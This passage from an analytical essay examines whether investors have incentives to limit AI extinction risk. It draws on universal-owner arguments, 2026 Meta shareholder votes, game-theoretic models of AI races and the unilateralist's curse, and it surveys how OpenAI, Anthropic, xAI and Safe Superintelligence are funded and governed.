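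Gordon's claim is also stronger on the direction of investors' incentives than on their size. Investors and the public both gain from a lower risk of extinction, but the public has far more at stake. If the original deal carried a 0.05% risk of extinction, the $2 trillion owner would expect to gain $2 billion and lose $1 billion. It would approve the deal, even though the deal would kill 4 million people on average.

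### Why the largest owners may do little

Gosling proposes two tests for any action an investor wants to justify as a universal owner. Achieving the goal must be credibly linked to better risk-adjusted returns across the portfolio, and investors must plausibly be able to achieve it. He applies these tests to limiting global warming to 1.5°C and has doubts about both. It is unclear whether that target is the best one for a portfolio, and the research he reviews finds that investors have very little influence over the climate.

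Preventing extinction passes the first test more easily, because extinction would wipe out every portfolio. A particular safety measure still has to reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, and nobody can estimate well whether it does. The second test is much harder to pass, and most of the critics' objections concern it.

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Roberto Tallarita (2023) mainly challenges the hope that index funds, which hold every company in a market index, will slow climate change. These funds can pressure only listed companies, and insiders often control those. Tallarita studied the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. In two thirds of them, insiders held more than 5% of the shares. Among those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94% had insiders who held more than 20%. Index funds face the same two obstacles in AI, because OpenAI is still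 private and Meta's founder controls most of its votes.

He also shows that index funds' losses reflect only part of the damage. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. A drought there would barely affect those funds. This objection is weaker for extinction, which would reach every market, but the funds' losses would still include only the value of their shares, not the deaths of eight billion people.

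He also objects that investors heavily discount the distant future. Tallarita (2021), summarizing an earlier draft, imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate losses in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which many experts recommend for climate damage, the fund would pay up to $777 million today to prevent those losses. At 7%, a typical rate for share investors, it would pay no more than $1.6 million.

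The gap is much smaller if the danger is near. To avoid the same loss in ten years' time, the fund would pay about $8.2 billion today at a discount rate of 2% and $5.1 billion at 7%. An investor who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within a decade therefore can't use discounting to justify ignoring it. Discounting still lowers the investor's estimate of how much value extinction would destroy, because share prices give almost no weight to profits a century away.

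Managers have weaker incentives than the owners they work for. Suppose a manager charges 0.05% a year on a $2 trillion portfolio. If it spends money on making AI companies safer and this raises the portfolio's value by $10 billion, its fees rise by only $5 million a year. Rival managers that hold the same shares benefit without paying. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, whose work UAO Research (2026) summarizes, argue that these incentives lead large managers to do too little and to defer to company executives.

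Even the $5 million may not appear. Fees rise only if share prices do, and prices won't respond to a lower risk of extinction unless traders had already allowed for that risk. A manager who helped prevent extinction would have the same returns as one who did nothing and was lucky, minus any profit lost to the safety measures, so clients would probably prefer the second manager.

Managers also owe duties to clients whose interests differ. A firm might run one fund that holds the whole market and another that holds only technology companies. Pushing AI companies to slow down could help the first fund's clients and hurt the second's. Tallarita sees such conflicts as a serious legal obstacle to climate campaigns. The conflicts are somewhat milder for extinction, since no client profits from it, but clients may still disagree about how likely it is and how much profit to give up to reduce the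 risk.

Expertise is another problem. Goshen and Hamdani (2023), in *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, say that cutting emissions takes detailed knowledge of each company and coordination across the economy, and that large managers can provide neither. Judging whether an AI laboratory has tested a model properly is probably even harder for a firm that mainly tracks indexes. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that such campaigns would benefit diversified investors after costs, and notes that these investors have other ways to deal with harm that one holding does to another.

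Most of this evidence comes from climate change, which develops slowly and involves thousands of companies. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so investors would have fewer to understand and persuade. That would make coordination easier, but it wouldn't address private ownership, low fees or a founder who can outvote everyone else. Goshen and Hamdani think large managers would achieve more by lobbying for regulation, which they already have plenty of experience doing. Gosling also recommends working on government policy.

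### How shareholders voted on AI in 2026

Shareholders of Meta, which develops its own AI models, voted on two proposals about AI at the company's annual meeting on May 27, 2026. One called for a report on how the company oversees the use of data in AI, and the other for an assessment of data protection in its chatbots. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the first received about 504 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against, or 10.2% support. The second received 6.6%.

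UAO Research reported that the best-supported AI proposal won about 27% of the vote, and took this as a sign of rising support. The company's filing shows that the 27% went to a proposal for an annual vote on executive pay.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, 2026). His shares carry ten votes each, while those sold to the public carry one. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* (2026) recalculated the results without his votes, assuming he had opposed every shareholder proposal.

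| Proposal | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment for AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Change to the two classes of shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |

Founder control decided the last two votes, but the AI proposals would have failed without it because most other shareholders also opposed them. AI proposals have won little support elsewhere too. UAO Research cites a count of eight AI proposals at four US companies in 2026, and says that one on AI bias at IBM, which has no controlling founder, won only 2.4%. It puts support for AI proposals at Apple, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Lyft in 2025 between single digits and the low teens. Meta's 10.2% fits that range and doesn't suggest that support is growing.

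These votes are weak evidence of how investors view the risk of extinction. Neither of Meta's AI proposals mentioned extinction in its title, and a shareholder who worried about it might still have thought a report on data use was a waste of money. Large owners may also have more influence in private conversations, which the votes don't record. But the requests were modest, and if most investors won't ask a company for a report, they seem unlikely to demand that it give up profits.

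Large owners can also vote against directors. Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, one of the investors closest to being a universal owner, objected to the reappointment of John Elkann to Meta's board. Elkann kept his seat with 82.7% of the official vote, but by the newsletter's calculation he won only 44.6% excluding Zuckerberg's shares. The opposition may have had nothing to do with AI, since Elkann had missed more than a quarter of the board and committee meetings he should have attended in 2025.

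Outside shareholders may soon find it even harder to challenge Zuckerberg. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) announced a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta plans to create in January 2027 and distribute to all its shareholders. A committee of independent directors recommended the plan. Companies through which Zuckerberg holds 56.1% of the votes approved it in writing on October 20, so Meta did not need a shareholder meeting.

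Zuckerberg will be able to sell some of the new shares without giving up any control. Selling them would protect part of his fortune if Meta did badly, but he would lose the proceeds too if humanity went extinct. Union pension funds and other shareholders have sued in Delaware to stop the plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

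## Allowing for rivals who would fund the project anyway

The break-even calculation includes only the danger that an investor's own decision adds. If she turns down a dangerous company and another investor takes her place in the funding round, she gives up the profit but the danger hardly changes.

The owner with $2 trillion of other assets expected $2 billion from a deal and broke even at an added extinction risk of 0.1%. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of causing human extinction if it gets the money. If nobody else would fund it, the owner's investment adds the full 1%, so the owner should refuse. If there is a 95% chance that someone else would, the investment adds only 0.05%, so the owner should accept. The owner breaks even when the chance that someone else would fund the company is 90%.

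Other investors can reason in the same way. Suppose any one of twenty such owners could supply the money. If each expects another to invest, each wants the deal and the company gets funded. The owner that wins the deal gains $2 billion on average and loses $20 billion to the 1% risk, so even the winner would have done better if all twenty had refused. But if each is confident that the others will refuse, each expects that investing would add the full 1% risk, and so refuses. Both outcomes are stable, and the owners' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

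An investor's money is easier to replace in some rounds than in others. A small fund that stays out of a popular round changes almost nothing. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars has few possible backers, and losing one could delay the round, shrink it or lower the company's valuation. Even a delay may reduce the danger if safety research continues in the meantime.

### How the cost of a catastrophe cancels out

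Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version of the argument that refusing is pointless. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. Their average payoffs are:

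Leader: (1-S)πV - (1-π)D - I

Follower: SπV - (1-π)D

The follower bears the same expected loss, (1-π)D, although it deployed nothing. Subtracting the second payoff from the first therefore removes D and leaves (1-2S)πV - I. Leading beats following once V exceeds

V_P = I/[(1-2S)π]

Leading has a positive expected value only once V exceeds a different threshold:

V_S = [I + (1-π)D]/[(1-S)π]

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything.

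| Cost of catastrophe to each state (D) | Racing begins when the prize exceeds (V_P) | Deployment has positive value when the prize exceeds (V_S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 112.2 | 111.1 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 5 and a catastrophe costs 100, the leader's average payoff is -6.5 and the follower's is -10. Both states would get zero if neither deployed, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy too, because -6.5 is better than -10. Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers both payoffs by 90 and leaves the choice unchanged. The gap here is V_S minus V_P. One of Tan's propositions uses V_P minus V_S and says it grows with D. The sign is wrong, but the gap does widen as D grows.

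The probability of a catastrophe does affect the threshold for racing. If the chance of safety fell from 90% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 1.11 to 2, because the leader would be less likely to collect the prize. The size of the harm would still have no effect. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would have to change the payoffs to slow the race, for example by leading governments to impose liability or prize-sharing. Merely convincing both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought would not be enough.

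Applying this to investors is an inference, since Tan's players are states deciding whether to deploy a finished system. An investor decides earlier, and her money only makes deployment more likely. She also has options that Tan's follower lacks. If she passes on one laboratory, she can buy shares in another, or own companies that will benefit from AI whoever develops it. The shared loss is the part of the model that carries over best, because turning down the round doesn't protect an investor from a catastrophe that the laboratory causes with someone else's money.

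### What the cancellation depends on

D cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the first state waits, and otherwise nobody does. The expected loss from waiting is then q(1-π)D instead of (1-π)D. If the winner takes everything, the first state prefers to deploy when V exceeds [I + (1-q)(1-π)D]/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D is 100 | Threshold if D is 1,000 |
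|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

Tan's two thresholds are the top and bottom rows. Even a 10% chance that restraint would work makes the size of the catastrophe, D, matter again, and if D is large enough, that small chance dominates the decision. D is enormous for extinction, so an investor who argues that someone else will fund the project anyway needs to be very nearly certain of it, and few investors could know that about a company's other possible backers.

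Tan's basic model also assumes that both states are equally safe. If a state instead thinks it has a 90% chance of deploying safely and its rival only 80%, leading prevents an expected loss of 10 when D is 100. Tan calls this the saviour premium. In this example it exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy an AGI even if it had no economic value. When a state thinks it is safer than its rival, a larger D makes it more eager to race. This is a good reason to go first if the rival would in fact deploy and is less safe, but each state may think the other is less safe, and they can't both be right. An investor who backs the laboratory she considers most careful is reasoning in a similar way and could make a similar mistake.

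The effect reverses if the rival is safer. If the rival has a 95% chance of being safe and the first state has a 90% chance, the threshold is 6.7 when D is 100 and 56.7 when D is 1,000. The rival might be safer just because it would deploy later. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but the payoffs are for leading and following at the same date, so they leave out any benefit from the delay.

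The size of the winner's share matters less than one might expect. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, racing would begin at 2.2 instead of 1.11, but deployment would have positive value only above 16.3. With D at 100, the gap between these two thresholds closes only when the follower gets about 48%. It is unclear how close AI is to a winner-takes-all market. Investors have valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, which could mean they expect the two to share the market or can't tell which will take it.

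### When a large danger makes restraint stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result by treating the rival's behaviour as a choice. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

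If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's average winnings by (0.5-x)(A-B), or 20. The table gives one country's payoff after subtracting the shared cost.

| Shared cost (c) | Rival's choice | Payoff from baseline pace | Payoff from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 50 |
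| 30 | Accelerate | 10 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each instead of 60, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, a country with a cautious rival does better by staying cautious. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it still gains 20 by accelerating, just as it would at a cost of 10, because it will bear the cost either way.

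Tan's cancellation therefore also appears in this model, in the rows where the rival accelerates. Tan says the difference arises because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas a state already in a race must take its rival's acceleration as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the RAND model with bridging an older dispute between researchers who saw a prisoner's dilemma and those who thought the danger already made mutual restraint the only sound strategy. For investors, a large danger can sustain a joint refusal, but each needs some assurance that the others will refuse.

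The RAND model also assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and dropping the assumption can change the result. If the danger to each side is 30 when one country accelerates and 55 when two do, joining the race adds 25 to the danger and only 20 to average winnings, so a country should hold back even if its rival accelerates. A second dangerous laboratory could add to the danger in the same way, in which case the first laboratory's existence wouldn't excuse the second's investors.

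The two countries may also cooperate for longer if they move repeatedly. Suppose AGI could arrive in any round, and each country benefits from its own progress until then. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can keep both cautious if AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round and both benefit more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual racing. It works only if each can see what the other is doing.

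*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximizing firms, whose situation is closer to an investor's. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up about 5 points of annual profit growth. If only the leader slows, it gives up about 10 points. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. If that risk is below about 5%, they can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 5% and 10%, racing and a joint slowdown are both stable, and above 10% permanent racing is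 not stable. At 4%, they would race even though the chance of disaster within ten years was about a third.

In this model, a leader can reduce the danger alone because the risk depends on the most capable system and a slower rival takes time to catch up. The rival in Tan's model deploys at once, so holding back would not delay the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also note that the firms in their model count only their own lost profits, and would slow down at lower levels of risk if they cared about the wider harm as well.

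Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 12%, a joint slowdown at a risk of 5.5% a year lasts only if firms see each other's internal progress within about 17 months. At a risk of 5.1%, the limit is a little over three months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in the firms to shorten the lag.

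Racing can persist even when a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which an unsafe developer facing a cautious rival earns about 122 if nothing goes wrong, compared with 59 if both are cautious. Unsafe development is the only stable outcome until the chance of losing everything reaches about 52%, and it remains one of two stable outcomes up to about 92%. These thresholds depend on the prizes in the game, so they are not estimates for real laboratories.

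### The most optimistic funder decides

Investors may also disagree about whether a project is dangerous. If any one of them can fund it alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it gets funded. If ten investors judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that none approves it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The project therefore gets funded about 89% of the time.

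Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens even when everyone wants only the common good and nobody is biased. Errors average out across the group, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it is usually too high. One of their cases is the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do so in 1859.

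The 89% figure assumes that the funders' mistakes are independent and that one funder is enough. If all ten relied on the same misleading presentation and erred together, the chance would be 20%. If their mistakes were independent but the project needed money from at least three of them, it would be 32%. Very large rounds usually need several investors, so the curse should be weaker there than for a cheap project such as an experiment with a dangerous virus.

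The curse also makes cautious funders easier to replace. If one of ten funders correctly sees the danger and refuses, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine will approve the project by mistake. If the project carries a 1% risk of extinction, the refusal reduces that risk by only 0.13 percentage points. With fifteen funders, the reduction would be 0.04 points, below the 0.1% at which the $2 trillion owner breaks even, so that owner could understand the danger perfectly and still invest.

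A funder can correct for the curse by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had turned it down. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the effect in a simple case, where true values average zero and both the values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but if four people are able to act, each should act only on an estimate above 1.

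The funders could also vote. Requiring approval from more than half of the ten would reduce the chance of funding the harmful project from 89% to 0.6%. But the vote would exclude the people the project might kill, and any investors who had already left the field because they thought such work was too dangerous.

A majority vote would also have blocked many good companies. If each of ten investors has a 20% chance of recognizing a promising startup, then by the same arithmetic, it has an 89% chance of finding a backer. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most people opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, makes this point its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than those who did harm.

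Letting a single investor decide whether to fund a project is sensible when a mistake loses only the money invested, but it is much harder to defend when the project could cause extinction.

### Owning shares in both competitors

An investor who owns shares in two competing laboratories gains little when one takes business from the other. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022) sets out the general theory. Companies are supposed to serve their shareholders, and if those shareholders also own shares in a competitor, that means giving some weight to the competitor's profits. The companies may therefore compete less.

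Suppose a laboratory could gain $20 billion by releasing a model early, $18 billion of it at a rival's expense, but the release would raise the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Two investors each have $1 trillion of other assets, so the added risk costs each of them $500 million on average. One owns 5% of the first laboratory and would gain $1 billion from the early release, so she supports it. The other owns 5% of both laboratories and would gain only $100 million, so she opposes it.

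In Tan's model, an investor with equal stakes in both sides receives the same share of the prize whoever wins, so she has no reason to pay for either side to be first. She can also ask both sides to slow down, which deals with the RAND model's problem of not knowing what the rival will do. She has less reason to want restraint if a third laboratory that she doesn't own could overtake both, or if faster development would increase the whole industry's profits instead of moving them from one company to another.

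The best-known evidence comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu 2018) found that ticket prices on US routes rose with the degree to which the same investors owned the competing airlines. The relationship held in an analysis that used only the ownership changes that followed the merger of two large asset managers. *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (Tecu 2021) described the work as potentially the first empirical evidence that this widespread pattern of ownership reduced competition.

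Dennis, Gerardi and colleagues (2022) rejected the finding in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. Part of the dispute is about measurement. The usual index of common ownership combines investors' stakes with the airlines' market shares, so a link between the index and prices could be due to either. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that ownership changes do predict prices when a test properly separates stakes from market shares, and that their original estimates were too low.

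The type of owner may matter too. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares were higher where common ownership within the airline industry had increased, but lower where investors' holdings across industries had increased. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, was associated with lower fares, and ownership by other common shareholders with higher ones. One explanation is that an investor who owns the whole economy also owns the companies that buy plane tickets. By the same logic, a universal owner might want AI laboratories to compete, while an investor who owns only laboratories might not.

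Even if the airline result is right, it concerns prices, and a laboratory could raise its prices without spending longer on safety tests. Owners also need to be able to influence managers, through votes, board seats or pay. An investor with small or non-voting stakes in several laboratories may want them to slow down but be unable to make them, particularly where founders control the votes. Her money may meanwhile help each of them go faster. The theory does not establish how far AI investors hold competing stakes, or how much control those stakes give them.

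## Comparing the theory with how frontier laboratories are funded

Frontier laboratories develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes more money than earlier startups ever raised. If investors treat these laboratories as ordinary venture bets, we should expect a fund that can't tell which one will win to buy shares in several. The price it pays should depend on a laboratory's models and revenue and hardly at all on signs of danger, because the fund would lose no more money in a catastrophe than in a bankruptcy. We should also expect the fund to rarely ask for safety measures that would slow a laboratory down.

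Four laboratories provide a test of the theory: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The test is imperfect because investors who thought the danger was imaginary would behave in much the same way.

### Where the money came from

| Laboratory | First backers | Main later backers | Latest reported valuation |
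|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donors, from 2015 | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Wealthy individuals, 2021 | Amazon, Google, investment funds, public shareholders | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| xAI | Musk and venture funds, 2023-24 | Gulf investors, Nvidia, SpaceX shareholders | Part of SpaceX, about $1.77 trillion (June 2026) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture funds, 2024 | Venture funds, Alphabet, Nvidia | $32 billion (April 2025) |

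Philanthropists provided early funding for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and by its own account collected about $130 million in donations, some of it from Musk. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on extinction risk, led the round. Most of Anthropic's next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, which invested about $500 million in 2022, the year he said he would take Cowen's hypothetical bet with the Earth at stake. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund.

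Technology companies became the main source of money once the laboratories needed huge amounts of computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) names Nvidia and Amazon as investors in the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March 2026. OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves $12 billion, about a tenth of the round, for all other investors, including venture funds. SoftBank runs venture funds, but it invests mostly its own and borrowed money. Counting it as a venture investor would raise the venture share to about a third at most.

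Anthropic's records allow a better estimate. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public.) Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* compiles reported investments by the best-known funds. Eight private investment firms, including Sequoia, Menlo Ventures and ICONIQ, account for about $21.5 billion, or 15% of the money Anthropic had raised. Several of the eight are not venture firms in the usual sense. Coatue, for example, began as a hedge fund, and ICONIQ manages money for rich families. The list is incomplete, but even if the missing funds invested as much again, private funds would have supplied less than a third of the total. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC invested another $4.5 billion.

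The funds that arrived early have made the kind of return that venture capital depends on:

| Fund | First investment | Reported investment | Reported value of stake | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2023 | $1 billion | $14 billion | 14 |
| Spark Capital | 2023 | $777 million | $7 billion | 9 |
| ICONIQ Capital | 2025 | $6 billion | $17 billion | 2.8 |

If Menlo had held its stake in a single fund with no losses on other investments, 20% carried interest on the gain would be $2.6 billion. ICONIQ's multiple is excellent for a two-year investment, but it would offset few failed investments.

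Anthropic raised its next large amount from public shareholders when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each. Anthropic also sold another $26 billion of shares privately to technology companies. The two sales raised about $105 billion and reduced the eight funds' share of all the money Anthropic had raised to about 9%.

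Many of the new owners will hold Anthropic shares only because their pensions or other savings follow an index, whatever they think of the risks. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that index-tracking funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. At the offer price, 30% would be worth about $24 billion, more than the eight private firms invested in total.

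xAI's early backers included venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, investors from the Gulf and Nvidia. It has belonged to Musk's rocket company since February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for the June listing, shows that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and took $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion of capital spending. The division that runs the Starlink satellite service made $4.4 billion. People who bought SpaceX shares for the rockets and satellites are therefore paying for an AI laboratory as well.

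Safe Superintelligence is the closest of the four to a pure venture bet. It raised $1 billion from venture investors in September 2024, when it had no product and planned to spend several years on research before selling one. Seven months later, a new round valued it at $32 billion. The venture firm Greenoaks led that round, and Alphabet and Nvidia joined it.

Venture reasoning can therefore explain most of the money at Safe Superintelligence, but only a small part at OpenAI and Anthropic. Early investors were more important than their share of the dollars suggests, though. Few people would fund a new laboratory in 2021, and Anthropic had to get started before it could attract Amazon. Tallinn was the investor most worried about extinction, and his round may have mattered more to Anthropic's existence than any later one, although it supplied less than a thousandth of the money.

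### Investors who own several rivals

Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors. A partner who sits on one company's board learns its plans, and founders don't want a rival to hear them. In 2020 Sequoia gave up a $21 million stake in the payments startup Finix after deciding that Finix competed with Stripe, another company it had invested in.

OpenAI tried to enforce the old norm against funding competitors. Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round in October 2024 not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The request had little lasting effect. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI in 2021 and in xAI and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it put a reported $3 billion into Anthropic in 2026.

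| Investor | Laboratories whose shares it has bought |
|---|---|
| Sequoia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence |
| Altimeter | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Coatue | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Alphabet | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (and it owns Google DeepMind, a laboratory of its own) |

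Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, moved to fund a competitor as well in November 2025. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

Investors who believe in a power law and doubt they can pick the winner would be expected to behave this way, but portfolio reasoning may not be the only cause. A $2 billion stake in a late round often comes without a board seat, so the old worry about leaked secrets matters less. The laboratories also need more money than any group of loyal investors could supply, so they can't easily demand exclusivity.

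Fund managers have their own reason to buy into every laboratory. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* describes managers as promising their limited partners "access" to the laboratories more than skill in picking companies. A manager who has raised a fund on that promise can't easily leave out one of the leading laboratories.

An investor who would rather see all her laboratories slow down can do little about it without votes.

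### What investors can demand

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, owned 14.7% and 13.7% of the company after the listing, but their shares carry no voting rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would own 23.8% if it turned all its convertible notes into shares, but it would still have no vote.

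Anthropic's seven founders hold one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four of the seven directors answer to a trust that the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents as a safeguard for extreme events. A large investor who became alarmed could not outvote the founders and might be unable to sell quickly, because holders of more than 0.5% of the company may have to keep their shares for up to a year.

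Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. At OpenAI, Microsoft owned about 27% after a reorganization in October 2025, but a nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

Investors can demand conditions when they decide whether to buy, and they have done so. In the October 2024 round, according to Reuters, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not reorganize within two years and remove the cap on their returns. SoftBank's 2025 commitment of $40 billion would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not made a similar change by the end of that year. It is hard to find a comparable case in which investors made funding depend on a slower release or a stricter safety test.

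Investors had no formal rights in their best-known intervention. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. His departure had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board had not accused him of endangering anyone, so the campaign to reinstate him was not a rejection of safety. But it showed that a board with full legal control could not hold out against its staff and investors.

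Analysts have considered governance mainly for its effect on price. In a scorecard published before Anthropic's prospectus, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and warned that the final score could be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on how much control the founders had and whether the trust kept its status. PitchBook also looked for a credible plan to use several suppliers of computing power after 2029.

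Buyers also accepted having little information about how much of their money would go towards preventing a catastrophe. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Their only data came from Anthropic's separate statement that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

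Some of the evidence counts against the theory. Tallinn backed Anthropic because of the company's concern with safety, and the investors in Safe Superintelligence agreed to wait years for a product. Later investors bought into Anthropic even though its board is allowed to put the public's interests ahead of theirs. In most of these cases the founders designed the restriction and the investors accepted it to get shares. Accepting a restriction is weaker evidence than demanding one would be, but it suggests that a founder with enough willing investors can get safety terms that no investor would have asked for.

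The suppliers may have the most leverage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but the company could not train its next models without their chips and data centres. Any of them could write safety conditions into a supply contract.

### Investors who warn about extinction and investors who don't

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that a laboratory focused on safety was welcome, but that helping to create one also meant proliferation. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Asianet Newsable still listed him as an Anthropic investor in November 2026.

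Ian Hogarth, a British investor with a stake in Anthropic, published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023. He feared that the race could destroy humanity and wanted governments to take charge of the most dangerous research. When he became head of the British government's AI taskforce that June, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build such AI. His small stake had probably not changed how fast Anthropic moved, and it may have helped him understand the company, but almost any investor in a large round could give the same excuse.

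Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter, set up xAI that same month. His case and Tallinn's show that people who believe in the danger sometimes fund laboratories anyway. Each may have thought that a laboratory he trusted would be safer than its rivals, though they trusted different laboratories.

Marc Andreessen's venture firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that a machine is not alive and has no wants or goals of its own. If he is right, the added extinction risk is zero and every break-even calculation favours investing.

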